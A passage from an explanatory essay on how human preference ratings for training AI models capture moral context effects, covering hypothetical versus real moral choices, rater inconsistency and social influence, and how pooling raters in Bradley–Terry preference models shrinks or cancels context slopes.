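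A follow-up experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues supports the view that format and detail mattered. It tested three fuller versions in which the money and shocks were still imaginary, and people kept more money as the versions became more realistic. In the most realistic one, participants met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions. The amount they kept did not differ detectably from that in the real task, though the two groups had only 15 and 20 people. Much of the original gap may therefore be due to the short description's lack of detail rather than the absence of real money. This matters for preference data because raters usually work from short descriptions too.

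But real situations don't always make people more selfish or less principled. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* discusses an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues (2018) in which participants could press a button to divert a painful but non-lethal shock from five mice to one. Of the people who only read about this choice, 34% declined to press the button, compared with 16% of those who stood in front of the cages. People were more willing to harm one animal for the sake of five when they believed the harm was real. Questionnaires that researchers use to predict answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict these real decisions.

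Hypothetical answers can still help predict real choices. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports on people who had answered trolley dilemmas four or five years before facing similar choices about other participants' real payments. Their earlier answers were statistically significant predictors of their later choices. The averages for hypothetical and real choices could nevertheless differ greatly, because everyone's willingness can shift in the same direction while their order from least to most willing stays roughly the same.

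A context effect can also change direction between an imagined situation and a real one. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people took part in a game show in the laboratory and judged whether someone should press a button. More said yes when that person was a player than when they were in the audience. The difference had been reversed when participants only imagined the game. A preference model could therefore reproduce the answers to the written version perfectly and still predict the wrong direction of the effect for people taking part in the real game.

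### What people think an AI should do

Developers might respond that they don't need to predict human behaviour, because they want to know how an AI system should behave. That is a different question, and people's answers may depend on whether they are thinking about the machine or its makers. Chen and Xie (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Target Problem* with 1,002 adults in the United States. In their scenario, a mine train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing all of them. Someone can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

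Each participant read one of four versions. In one, a repairman stood at the switch, and in another, an advanced repair robot did. The third version used the same robot, with the added detail that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth was about the engineers' decision to program the robot to divert the train. Participants said whether the act was morally permissible and whether the repairman, robot or engineers should do it.

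| Judged in the story | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Judgements of the repairman and the robot did not differ detectably when the story left out the engineers. When the story mentioned them, the share of participants who thought the robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.008), although the robot's action was the same. Support was lower still when participants judged the engineers, at 13.4 points below support for the robot in the story without them (p = 0.001).

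Chen and Xie argue that developers therefore have to choose whether to align AI with the standards people apply to humans, to AI systems or to the designers of AI systems. They call this the alignment target problem. Their evidence that people judge designers more strictly than a human at the scene is weaker than their general conclusion suggests. The engineers scored 7.8 points below the repairman on "should" (p = 0.058) and 8.2 points below him on permissibility (p = 0.050). The clearest result is that reminding people of the robot's human origins changes how they judge the robot.

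There are at least two possible reasons. People may find programming a robot more troubling than making a single decision, because it turns one tragic choice into a standing rule for future cases. Or they may object to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions at all. Some of the participants' written explanations fit the second reason. The view that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot, and in 12.4% when the story mentioned its programmers. But it appeared in only 5.6% of explanations about the engineers, so it can't explain the whole pattern. Chen and Xie used a language model to classify the explanations and treat this analysis as exploratory.

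Even the questions of whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen drew different answers from 132 of the 1,002 participants. Forty-three said that it was permissible but should not happen, which makes sense if they thought it optional and preferred not to do it. The other 89, more than a quarter of those who called it impermissible, said that it should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without removing it. Some participants may instead have used "should" to mean only that the outcome would be better.

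The difference between standards for humans and machines may vary with the situation. Chen and Xie cite earlier research on dividing scarce resources, in which people were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit than that a human should. A preference model can't learn one fixed adjustment for "an AI is deciding" from such results. Chatbots also usually advise people rather than act. Whether a robot should confront an attacker is a different question from whether a chatbot should tell a frightened bystander to do so, and the mine train experiment did not cover advice.

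### When the instructions leave the question open

An instruction to "choose the better response" doesn't specify which of these questions raters should answer. If a response recommends stepping in, one rater may consider whether that would be right, another whether she would do it, and a third whether an AI should encourage a stranger to risk injury. If the dataset records only their choices, the question each rater had in mind becomes part of the hidden context.

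An invented example shows how this can distort a context effect. Suppose that when the risk is low, 73% of raters prefer stepping in to calling for help, whether they consider what is right or what they would do. When the risk is high, 73% of those who consider what is right still prefer stepping in, but only 27% of those who consider what they would do prefer it. The context effect on moral verdicts is then zero, while willingness falls by two points in score units.

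If half the raters answer each question, the pooled share who prefer stepping in falls from 73% to 50%. A preference model fitted to these choices learns a fall of one point in log-odds, which matches neither the change in verdicts nor the change in willingness. The size of the fall also depends on how many raters read the instruction each way. If one in five considers what they would do, the fall is about 0.4 points, and if four in five do, it is about 1.6. Two developers with equally careful raters and the same prompts could therefore find different effects of risk only because their instructions suggested different questions.

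The situation may influence whether people answer if an act is right or if they would do it themselves. Raters might judge a mild version of a case from a distance, but imagine themselves in the street when a knife is vividly described. Some of the knife's apparent effect would then come from raters switching questions. Collecting more ratings under the same instruction would measure the combined effect more precisely, but it would not separate the change in moral judgement from the change of question.

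## What a rating records and what it is taken to stand for

Even when the instructions make the question clear, some raters may not already have an opinion on it. A rater may never have thought about whether a bystander should step into a knife fight, for example, but will usually pick an option anyway. Developers then train on that choice as though it reported an opinion the rater already held.

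### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the ratings used to train AI have the same problem. They sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may differ next time. A measurement artefact comes from misreading the task or not paying attention. A genuine preference tends to stay the same when the question is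 repeated or reworded, and it helps predict what the person does.

To check whether a rater's answers are consistent, developers can show the same item twice, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. These checks can't detect a rater who consistently understands the question differently from everyone else. If one rater always reports what she thinks is right and another always reports what she would do, both will pass.

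Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where a rater scored an identical reply more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater answered without having an opinion. All 25 involved factual questions or routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks, which hardly call for an opinion. Only four of the 44 cases had ethical or political content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled view. On moral questions, people may more often have relevant considerations in mind but weigh them differently each time.

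Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The typical rater scored the two prompts at least 15 points apart in 37% of the similar pairs they saw. This figure overstates how inconsistent raters are, because it includes pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, so some of the differences counted as inconsistencies are context effects.

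Two pairs of prompts show how hard it can be to separate the effect of moral context from the effect of wording. In one pair, both prompts asked how to win children's trust online, but one specified children under 12 and the other teenagers aged 14 to 16. Raters scored the prompt about younger children about six points higher on average, as one would expect if they cared about vulnerability. In the other pair, both prompts requested the same dangerous manipulation of a nuclear reactor in different technical language, and their average scores differed by 15 points, more than twice the difference between the two age groups.

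That comparison has limits. Both prompts about children scored around 80 or above, which left less room for a difference. A single researcher judged the reactor prompts equivalent, though one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns, and a rater could reasonably think one of these more reckless. In the two other pairs that the researcher considered equivalent, the averages were almost identical, but individual scores still varied a great deal. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, though the increases and decreases cancelled out.

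This kind of scatter disappears from an average score, but random answers can still weaken a context effect in pairwise comparisons. Suppose every rater favours stepping in by two points when the risk is lower, and calling for help by one point when it is higher. The share choosing to step in would fall from 88% to 27% as the risk rose. If a fifth of the answers were coin tosses, the shares would be about 80% and 32%, and a preference model would estimate a fall of 2.2 points instead of 3. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, because the same proportion of the new answers would be coin tosses.

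### Asking people the same moral question again

Studies about who should receive a donated kidney provide some of the most direct evidence on how stable moral choices are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had about 60 choices, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeated choices harder to recognise.

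When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four choices that divided people most, they gave it between 86% and 90% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. Choices split 53 to 47 in favour of the first patient, and participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 participants.

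Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the example above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when the choice was close for them. The researchers estimated how close it was by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and comparing the two patients' scores.

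The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern because it gives two equally scored options the same chance of being chosen. Someone who wavers may therefore have a clear view that both patients have equally strong claims. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same option 75% of the time has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

Developers also can't avoid the problem by keeping only the choices on which people give stable answers. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult choices reveal the most about where someone draws the line. If 99 of 100 raters agree, the fitted score gap is 4.6 points, but if 98 agree, it is 3.9. At an even split, changing one answer moves the gap by only 0.04 points. Prompts on which almost everyone agrees can therefore show which option people prefer, but they are a poor measure of how strongly people prefer it. To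 learn how much a knife changes people's judgements, a developer needs some prompts that people find hard.

### Why answers change

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for reasons behind the changes. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of kidney choices. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six choices appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. Even the least stable choices were more consistent than coin tosses, which would depart from the more common answer 34% of the time on average over six showings.

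The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. They found three patterns:

- About half of the participants gave relatively stable answers. Over time, these people tended to rely more heavily on the facts that mattered most to them.
- Another 55 people often changed their answers but kept weighing many facts in much the same way.
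- The remaining 153 changed their answers often and also gave the facts different weights from one session to the next.

The people in the last group were also the hardest to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable participants. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict a choice a person makes almost at random.

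Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should treat a change in moral judgement differently depending on its cause. If people consider fewer facts because they are tired, developers may want to disregard their later answers, but if they have worked out what matters to them, those answers are better evidence of their views. But the choices look the same in both cases. A rater might begin by considering the attacker's knife, the victim's age and whether anyone else is nearby, but after fifty prompts consider only the knife. A preference model trained on her later answers will learn that the knife strongly affects her judgement and the victim's age hardly does, whether she has reached a firm moral view or just wants to finish.

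Asking people to explain their choices can reveal more than just asking them to choose. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and other researchers interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney. Participants gave different weight to the same facts about patients and used rules of thumb to make the decision easier. Some changed their minds, and some were unsure, for example because they lacked information they wanted. A survey with a fixed list of facts and two possible answers records none of this. In such a survey, a rater who wants to know whether the bystander can fight, or whether the police are already on their way, has to guess, and her unrecorded guess becomes part of the hidden context.

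### Seeing what other people think

A rating can also record what the rater has heard from others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room while collecting data for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Anthropic kept a similar channel on Slack. Such discussions can clear up confusion but can also spread one person's opinion to everyone else.

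A summary of other people's verdicts can change moral judgements. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each participant judged two dilemmas and reported their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged their two dilemmas again.

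The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group and 15.9% among people who saw how divided Reddit users were. Participants who learned that they were in the minority weakened their judgements 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. The information also increased the share of people who kept their verdict and became more confident, from 8.6% to 25.9% among those not already at maximum confidence.

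Other participants saw both the split and how certain each side had sounded. They weakened their judgements 12.1% of the time, so the extra information did not increase the effect of seeing the split. None of the displays included arguments or new facts about the dilemmas.

If raters see the majority's answer before giving their own, the dataset will probably overstate how much people agree. It could also overstate how much their judgements depend on context. Suppose most raters favour stepping in when the risk is low and calling for help when it is high. If some of the minority join the majority in each situation, the pooled judgements will differ more between the two situations than independent judgements would have.

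Chen and colleagues also explored whether people changed their judgements more often when a dilemma was serious or involved a vulnerable person. They found no consistent relationship with either. Participants were less likely to gain confidence when a dilemma involved a child than when it involved nobody vulnerable, but this may be a chance result, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number and some groups contained few dilemmas. The analysis measured how often people changed their judgements, not whom they blamed, so it doesn't show that a victim's vulnerability leaves moral verdicts unchanged.

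### Three roles for raters

Whether a developer should correct an unexpected rating depends on why they asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature made up of a representative group of the public.

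Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences. They tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne reads as treating raters as a source of evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a method in which a developer decides which groups' judgements determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

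These roles imply different ways of treating context effects, though Coyne doesn't apply them to risk or vulnerability. Suppose the designers believe a chatbot should stop recommending intervention once the attacker has a knife. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, a rater who still recommends intervention has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her. The right context slope is the one the designers would have given. Their judgement also determines how much weight to give to the victim being a child, even if most of the public would give it more.

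If raters are providing evidence, how to use their answers depends on what the evidence is about. How often people get hurt when they confront someone holding a knife is a factual question, and police officers or paramedics may know more about it than the average rater. Disagreement then suggests that somebody is wrong, and combining answers may help find the truth. But the designers may want to know how much danger the community thinks a person should accept to protect a child. For that they need a representative sample, and they should preserve disagreement because it is part of what they are measuring. Coyne argues that in such cases designers shouldn't judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree.

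If raters have authority, their view of how much a child's vulnerability matters counts because they were entitled to decide. Designers can't discard it just because they disagree, although Coyne allows that raters' discretion has limits. But designers needn't respect every pattern in the data. A representative panel that tends to choose whichever response appears first hasn't decided that first responses are better. The sensible remedy is to ask the panel again with the order reversed, which leaves the decision with the panel.

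Wording causes more trouble when designers want evidence of public opinion. They can randomise the order of two responses so that neither benefits overall, but they have to choose some wording for the question. If people support stepping in when a prompt says "protect the child" and oppose it when an otherwise identical prompt says "confront the attacker", neither result is obviously the community's real view.

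Coyne recommends dividing ratings into separate dimensions and choosing the most suitable role for raters in each. For the street example, a developer could ask experts how dangerous each response is, ask a representative group how much danger a bystander should accept, and set the chatbot's tone themselves. Raters who are told only to choose the better response have to guess which role they have. Even with separate ratings, someone still has to decide how much each dimension should count when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't settle this.

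### Which context effects a model should keep

We can tell without a theory that a knife is relevant to whether a bystander should step in and that the order of responses on a screen isn't. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a model shouldn't learn from surface wording or presentation order. Many effects in moral psychology are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant.

Vivid detail is one example. Raters may support stepping in more strongly when a prompt describes a child screaming than when it describes only someone threatening a child. The scream could be relevant because it shows how frightened the child is, but it could also, or instead, hold raters' attention. If it only holds their attention, the more restrained description should have produced the same judgement.

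People also disagree about whether closeness should matter. Many think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger, and would regard a chatbot that ignored this as morally obtuse. Others think an AI system should treat everyone's safety as equally important. A rater who recommends taking more risk to help a sister than a stranger isn't making an error in the way that a rater misled by the order of the responses is. Whether the model should copy her judgement is a moral question, and the answer may depend on whether the system is advising a brother or deciding where to send an ambulance.

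The victim's identity can matter for good and bad reasons at once. Replacing an off-duty state trooper with an undocumented immigrant may change how well the victim can defend themselves, or whether they would want the police involved. It may also trigger a rater's prejudices. A preference model receives only the resulting choices, so it can't keep the effects of the practical differences and discard the effect of prejudice.

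People may be right to let others' opinions influence their judgements. Chen and colleagues note that learning that others disagree can prompt someone to reconsider a mistaken view. But the confidence of people who share that view can also keep them from correcting it. The experiment found that judgements changed, but it could not determine whether the changes were improvements.

One possible test is to show raters both versions of a situation and ask whether the difference between them justifies their different answers. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest pointing out to people where their repeated answers conflict. The rater who scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0 would probably revise at least one score. Someone who was less supportive of stepping in when the attacker had a knife would probably stand by both answers.

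This test lets raters help decide which effects count, but it has weaknesses. People may give matching answers to two versions because they want to look consistent, even if they think the difference matters. They can also invent respectable reasons for a prejudice. And seeing the two versions together may change their judgement, just as raters in *Peering Through Preferences* often ranked responses differently when they could compare them directly.

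### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Many developers would prefer a simpler solution: removing unreliable raters before training. Ghafouri and colleagues give the strongest recent evidence that this can change the result. They split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, adding more of them won't make their errors cancel.

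The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent raters changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%, so the figure calls for some caution. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better preference model.

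A more serious problem is how this analysis measured inconsistency. It divided the variation in a rater's scores across different prompts on the same theme, such as harm to children, by the variation within random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. It did not compare a rater's answers to the same prompt. A low ratio was supposed to indicate stable preferences. But a rater who distinguishes between a predator's question and a worried parent's will have a higher ratio than one who thinks every prompt about harm to children is equally bad. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove the raters whose judgements depend most on context.

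Filtering can also impose the designers' moral views. In another part of the study, a single researcher decided which of two prompts should count as more harmful, partly on the principle that harming more vulnerable people is worse. If a rater scored the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points, the study treated this as a sign that the rater had no real opinion. Few people would object to this for the children's ages, where only 3% of raters gave such answers. But if a researcher used the same method for the trooper and the immigrant, which raters failed would depend on the researcher's politics.

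Coyne thinks removing raters who disagree with the designers is acceptable only if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. If their authority comes from representing the public, removing dissenters defeats the purpose of consulting them. It can also mislead outsiders, because a company might say the public chose its model's values when its own staff had removed the dissenters.

Repeating identical items avoids some of this, because it compares raters only with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest giving less weight to partly consistent raters instead of excluding them.

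Even this kind of filter can distort a context effect, because people waver most on close calls. Suppose that when the risk is low, all 100 raters favour stepping in by two points. When the risk is high, 60 of them are evenly torn and the other 40 favour calling for help by three points. The pooled share choosing to step in falls from 88% to 32%, and a preference model learns a fall of 2.8 points. If the developer shows the high-risk prompt five times and removes everyone whose answer changes, nearly all the torn raters go, while most of those who favour calling for help stay. The model then learns a fall of about 4.9 points, because the developer has treated ambivalent raters as unreliable.

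Repeating some easy prompts would help distinguish careless raters from torn ones. Participants in the kidney studies almost never contradicted themselves when the answer was obvious to nearly everyone, so a rater who often contradicts herself on easy prompts is probably not reading carefully. A rater who contradicts herself only when the attacker has a knife is more likely to be torn, and her changing answers are worth keeping.

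## Averaging raters who read the same situation

Suppose a prompt includes every important detail, such as whether the attacker has a knife and whether the stranger is a child or an able adult. Raters all read it and choose between a response that recommends stepping in and one that recommends walking away. They can still disagree because their baselines or context slopes differ, and the preference model isn't given information about who chose which response.

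### Why the pooled share survives

Training a preference model on comparisons is a form of logistic regression on differences between scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Fitting makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and Siththaranjan and colleagues write this loss in terms of the pooled share of raters who choose each option. For one prompt and two responses it is

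loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g)),

where p is the share of raters who prefer stepping in, and g is the model's score for stepping in minus its score for walking away. When g increases slightly, the loss changes at the rate σ(g) − p. This rate is zero only when σ(g) = p, so the best gap is the one whose predicted probability equals the pooled share. If 39% of raters choose stepping in, a flexible enough model predicts 39%.

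The same is true of every prompt. If 39% of raters choose stepping in when the stranger is an adult and 61% when the stranger is a child, the model predicts both figures. Its predictions differ by 22 percentage points, which is the average context effect among the raters. This holds whether the raters all respond to the child in the same way or in different ways.

The result holds only if a similar mix of raters judges both versions. If parents judge more of the prompts about children, the 22 points will partly reflect the difference between parents and other people. The result also depends on having enough data. Developers may have only one or two comparisons for a prompt, so the model has to estimate the share from similar prompts, and its estimates may differ less between "child" and "adult" than the raters' judgements do.

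Adding a third response causes a further problem. Suppose half the raters score stepping in at 2, calling for help at 0 and walking away at −2, while the other half score them at 0, 2 and 0. In the pool, stepping in and calling for help tie, and 88% prefer calling for help to walking away. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 88% also prefer stepping in to walking away, but only 74% do. No single set of scores can match all three shares. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores miss each share by about five percentage points. They do match how often each response wins on average, which is why the Borda count appears in the theory of pooled preferences. With more than two responses, then, pooling may preserve the average context effect only approximately.

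### Why scores can't be compared across situations

Because the predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores, comparisons leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, and that level can differ from prompt to prompt. Here are two sets of scores that fit the 39% and 61% equally well:

| Stranger | Response | Scores in model A | Scores in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Step in | 2.00 | 2.00 |
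| Adult | Walk away | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Child | Step in | 1.45 | 4.45 |
| Child | Walk away | 1.00 | 4.00 |

When the stranger is a child, the score for stepping in falls from 2.00 to 1.45 in model A and rises from 2.00 to 4.45 in model B. Neither change means anything, because the models differ only in a constant of 3 that the training data can't determine. Someone who looked only at model A's score for stepping in could conclude that vulnerability makes stepping in worse, even though more raters supported it when the stranger was a child.

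The context effect is the difference between the gaps in the two situations. Both models have a gap of −0.45 for the adult and 0.45 for the child, so both show an effect of 0.90.

In their theoretical analysis, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, partly because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. For example, if every rater prefers the same response, widening the gap between the scores always improves the fit slightly. The penalty also determines the constant added to the scores, because it is smallest when the scores for a set of alternatives sum to zero. This choice of constant is only a convention, so it doesn't show whether people think the child's situation is better or worse.

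### A shared slope shrinks

The gap of 0.90 predicts the pooled choices perfectly, but it can also mislead. Suppose the raters form two equal groups. When the stranger is an adult, the cautious group favours walking away by three points and the bold group favours stepping in by one, so their baselines are −3 and 1. Replacing the adult with a child moves everyone two points towards stepping in.

| Stranger | Cautious group choosing to step in | Bold group choosing to step in | Pooled share | Pooled gap |
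|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% | −0.45 |
| Child | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

Support rises by about 22 percentage points in each group and in the pool, so the preference model predicts the change in percentages correctly for both groups. But it learns a context slope of 0.90 in score units, while every rater in both groups has a slope of 2.

This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Around an even split, a person's score has to move only 0.90 points to take them from 39% to 61%. Most people in this example are further out on the curve, where the same change in percentage takes a much larger move. When the fitted model converts the pooled shares back into scores, it treats everyone in the pool as if they were near the middle.

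The shrinkage gets worse as the groups' baselines move further apart. In the next table, the average baseline is always −1 and every rater's slope is always 2.

| Baselines of the two groups | Pooled share for an adult | Pooled share for a child | Slope the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.00 |
| −2 and 0 | 31.0% | 69.0% | 1.60 |
| −3 and 1 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0.90 |
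| −4 and 2 | 44.9% | 55.1% | 0.41 |

For a small change in the situation that moves everyone equally, the exact relationship is

pooled slope = individual slope × (1 − V / (P(1 − P))).

P is the pooled share choosing to step in, and V is the variance of the raters' individual probabilities around it. If all raters have the same probability, V is zero and the slope doesn't shrink. If some would always step in and the rest never would, V equals P(1 − P) and the pooled slope is zero. In between, the pooled slope is smaller than the individual one. Statisticians call this the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, because it isn't a sampling error.

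Shrinkage does no harm if the developers only want to predict how a similar pool of raters would choose, but it matters when they apply the result to other people. Among users who resemble the bold group, 95% would choose stepping in to help the child, but the preference model predicts 61%.

It can also create an apparent interaction between risk and vulnerability. Suppose the figures above describe an attacker with a knife. Taking away the knife moves every rater another two points towards stepping in, whoever the victim is, so each rater's two effects add up. The pooled share is 61.1% if only one of the changes happens and 86.2% if both do. In score units, the first change adds 0.90 and the second adds 1.38. A flexible model will learn that the knife matters more when the victim is a child, although this isn't true of any rater. A model that assumed the effects add up and never saw the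 two changes together would predict 79% instead of 86%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters instead give numerical utilities, a model fitted by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, recovers the average utility across raters. If the two groups could report their preferences directly in score units, the average would move from −1 to 1 and keep the full slope of 2.

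People use rating scales differently. Someone who uses the whole range from 0 to 100 might raise a score by 40 points when the victim is a child, while someone who rarely leaves 50 to 70 might raise it by five and feel just as strongly. The average increase, 22.5 points, mostly reflects how the first person uses the scale. *PEBS* (2026), which studies this problem in preference models, notes that pooling such scores produces a model of an average rater who may not match any actual rater. It argues that a single model can predict individuals less accurately even when its overall accuracy is high.

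### Opposite slopes cancel

Raters may also respond to the same fact in opposite ways. Suppose every rater is equally likely to favour stepping in or walking away when the stranger is an adult. When the stranger is a child, half the raters move two points towards stepping in because a child can't defend herself. The others move two points towards walking away, perhaps because they fear that a fight would put her in more danger. Support for stepping in rises to 88% in the first group and falls to 12% in the second. The pooled share stays at 50%, so the preference model makes the same prediction for a child as for an adult.

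The model still predicts the pooled ratings correctly. But a developer who looked only at the pooled result could conclude that raters ignore vulnerability, even though vulnerability changed every rater's probability by 38 percentage points.

Raters' slopes are unlikely to cancel exactly. Judging by the experiments on vulnerability, they are more likely to differ in size than in direction. For example, the clusters of countries in the Moral Machine data all favoured the young, but some did so more strongly than others. Closeness and danger seem more likely to produce opposite slopes, because people can treat either one as a reason to act or to hold back.

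Raters with opposite slopes partly cancel each other out even when the two groups are not evenly balanced. If 70% of raters have a slope of 2 and 30% have a slope of −2, the pooled share rises from 50% to 65%, and the model learns a slope of 0.63. The individual slopes average 0.8, so some of the reduction comes from shrinkage.

The pooled effect can even be the opposite of the effect on most raters. Suppose 60% of raters have a slope of 0.5 and 40% have a slope of −2. When the stranger is a child, 62% of the larger group and 12% of the smaller group choose to step in, so the pooled share falls from 50% to 42%. The preference model then learns that a child's presence is a reason to walk away, even though most raters regard it as a reason to step in.

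Developers can't detect any of this from the pooled shares. The rise from 38.9% to 61.1% could come from the cautious and bold groups, each with a slope of 2, or from identical raters with a baseline of −0.45 and a slope of 0.90. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify how preferences are distributed among raters who differ. According to the review, developers need rankings of at least three responses to identify this distribution, which has led researchers to model groups of raters explicitly.

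### The dispute over average effects in surveys

Political scientists have had a similar argument about conjoint experiments. In these surveys, people choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office, whose features the researchers vary at random. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect of each feature. For a candidate's sex, this is the change in the probability that people choose the candidate when the candidate is a man instead of a woman. The calculation averages over respondents, the candidate's other features and the opponents.

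Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the average effect of a feature can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent has a consistent ranking of the candidates. A positive effect therefore doesn't establish that most people prefer the feature, though researchers often took it to mean that.

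*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020), a commentary on an earlier version of their paper, reproduces an example with five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three of the voters prefer any Republican to any Democrat, and prefer the man within each party. The other two prefer both women to both men. A majority therefore prefers a man to a woman of the same party, and men win three of the four possible contests against women. Yet being a man lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points, on average.

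The two voters who prefer women produce this result because they care more about a candidate's sex. It decides their choice in every contest between a man and a woman, whereas it decides the other three voters' choices only when both candidates are from the same party, so changing a candidate's sex alters fewer of those three voters' choices. The bystander example with slopes of 0.5 and −2 is similar, since a strongly affected minority changes more choices than a weakly affected majority.

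Imai thinks the two sides agree about the mathematics. Defenders of the average effect interpret it as an average difference in vote share, which it measures correctly. Critics are right that it doesn't show what the majority prefers. In Imai's view, they disagree only about which quantity is useful, which depends on the application. He lists two alternatives: the probability that a candidate with a feature wins a majority, and the fraction of voters who prefer candidates with that feature. Estimating either requires a model of people's preferences.

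Ganter (2021) argues in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that most researchers use the average effect to describe what people prefer, when it is suited only to estimating how a feature affects a profile's chance of selection. The average effect generally mixes preferences with effects of the profiles' composition, so Ganter proposes a different measure, the average component preference.

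Imai also warns that the average depends on which profiles the researchers include, unless the features don't interact. Summarising a preference model's response to vulnerability as one number has the same problem. Prompts about knife attacks could give a different average from prompts about shouting matches, even with the same model and raters.

More recent work tries to estimate the variation behind the average. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) uses a neural network to let preferences vary with respondents' characteristics. Hainmueller was one of the defenders of the average effect whose position Imai described, so a researcher can defend the average for some purposes and still want to know the distribution.

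The vote-share defence works well for a preference model meant to predict what share of raters will choose a response. It is less convincing when developers use the model to train a policy, because training can lead the policy to give a narrowly preferred response nearly every time, much as a candidate with 51% of the vote wins the whole office.

### How policy training changes the effect

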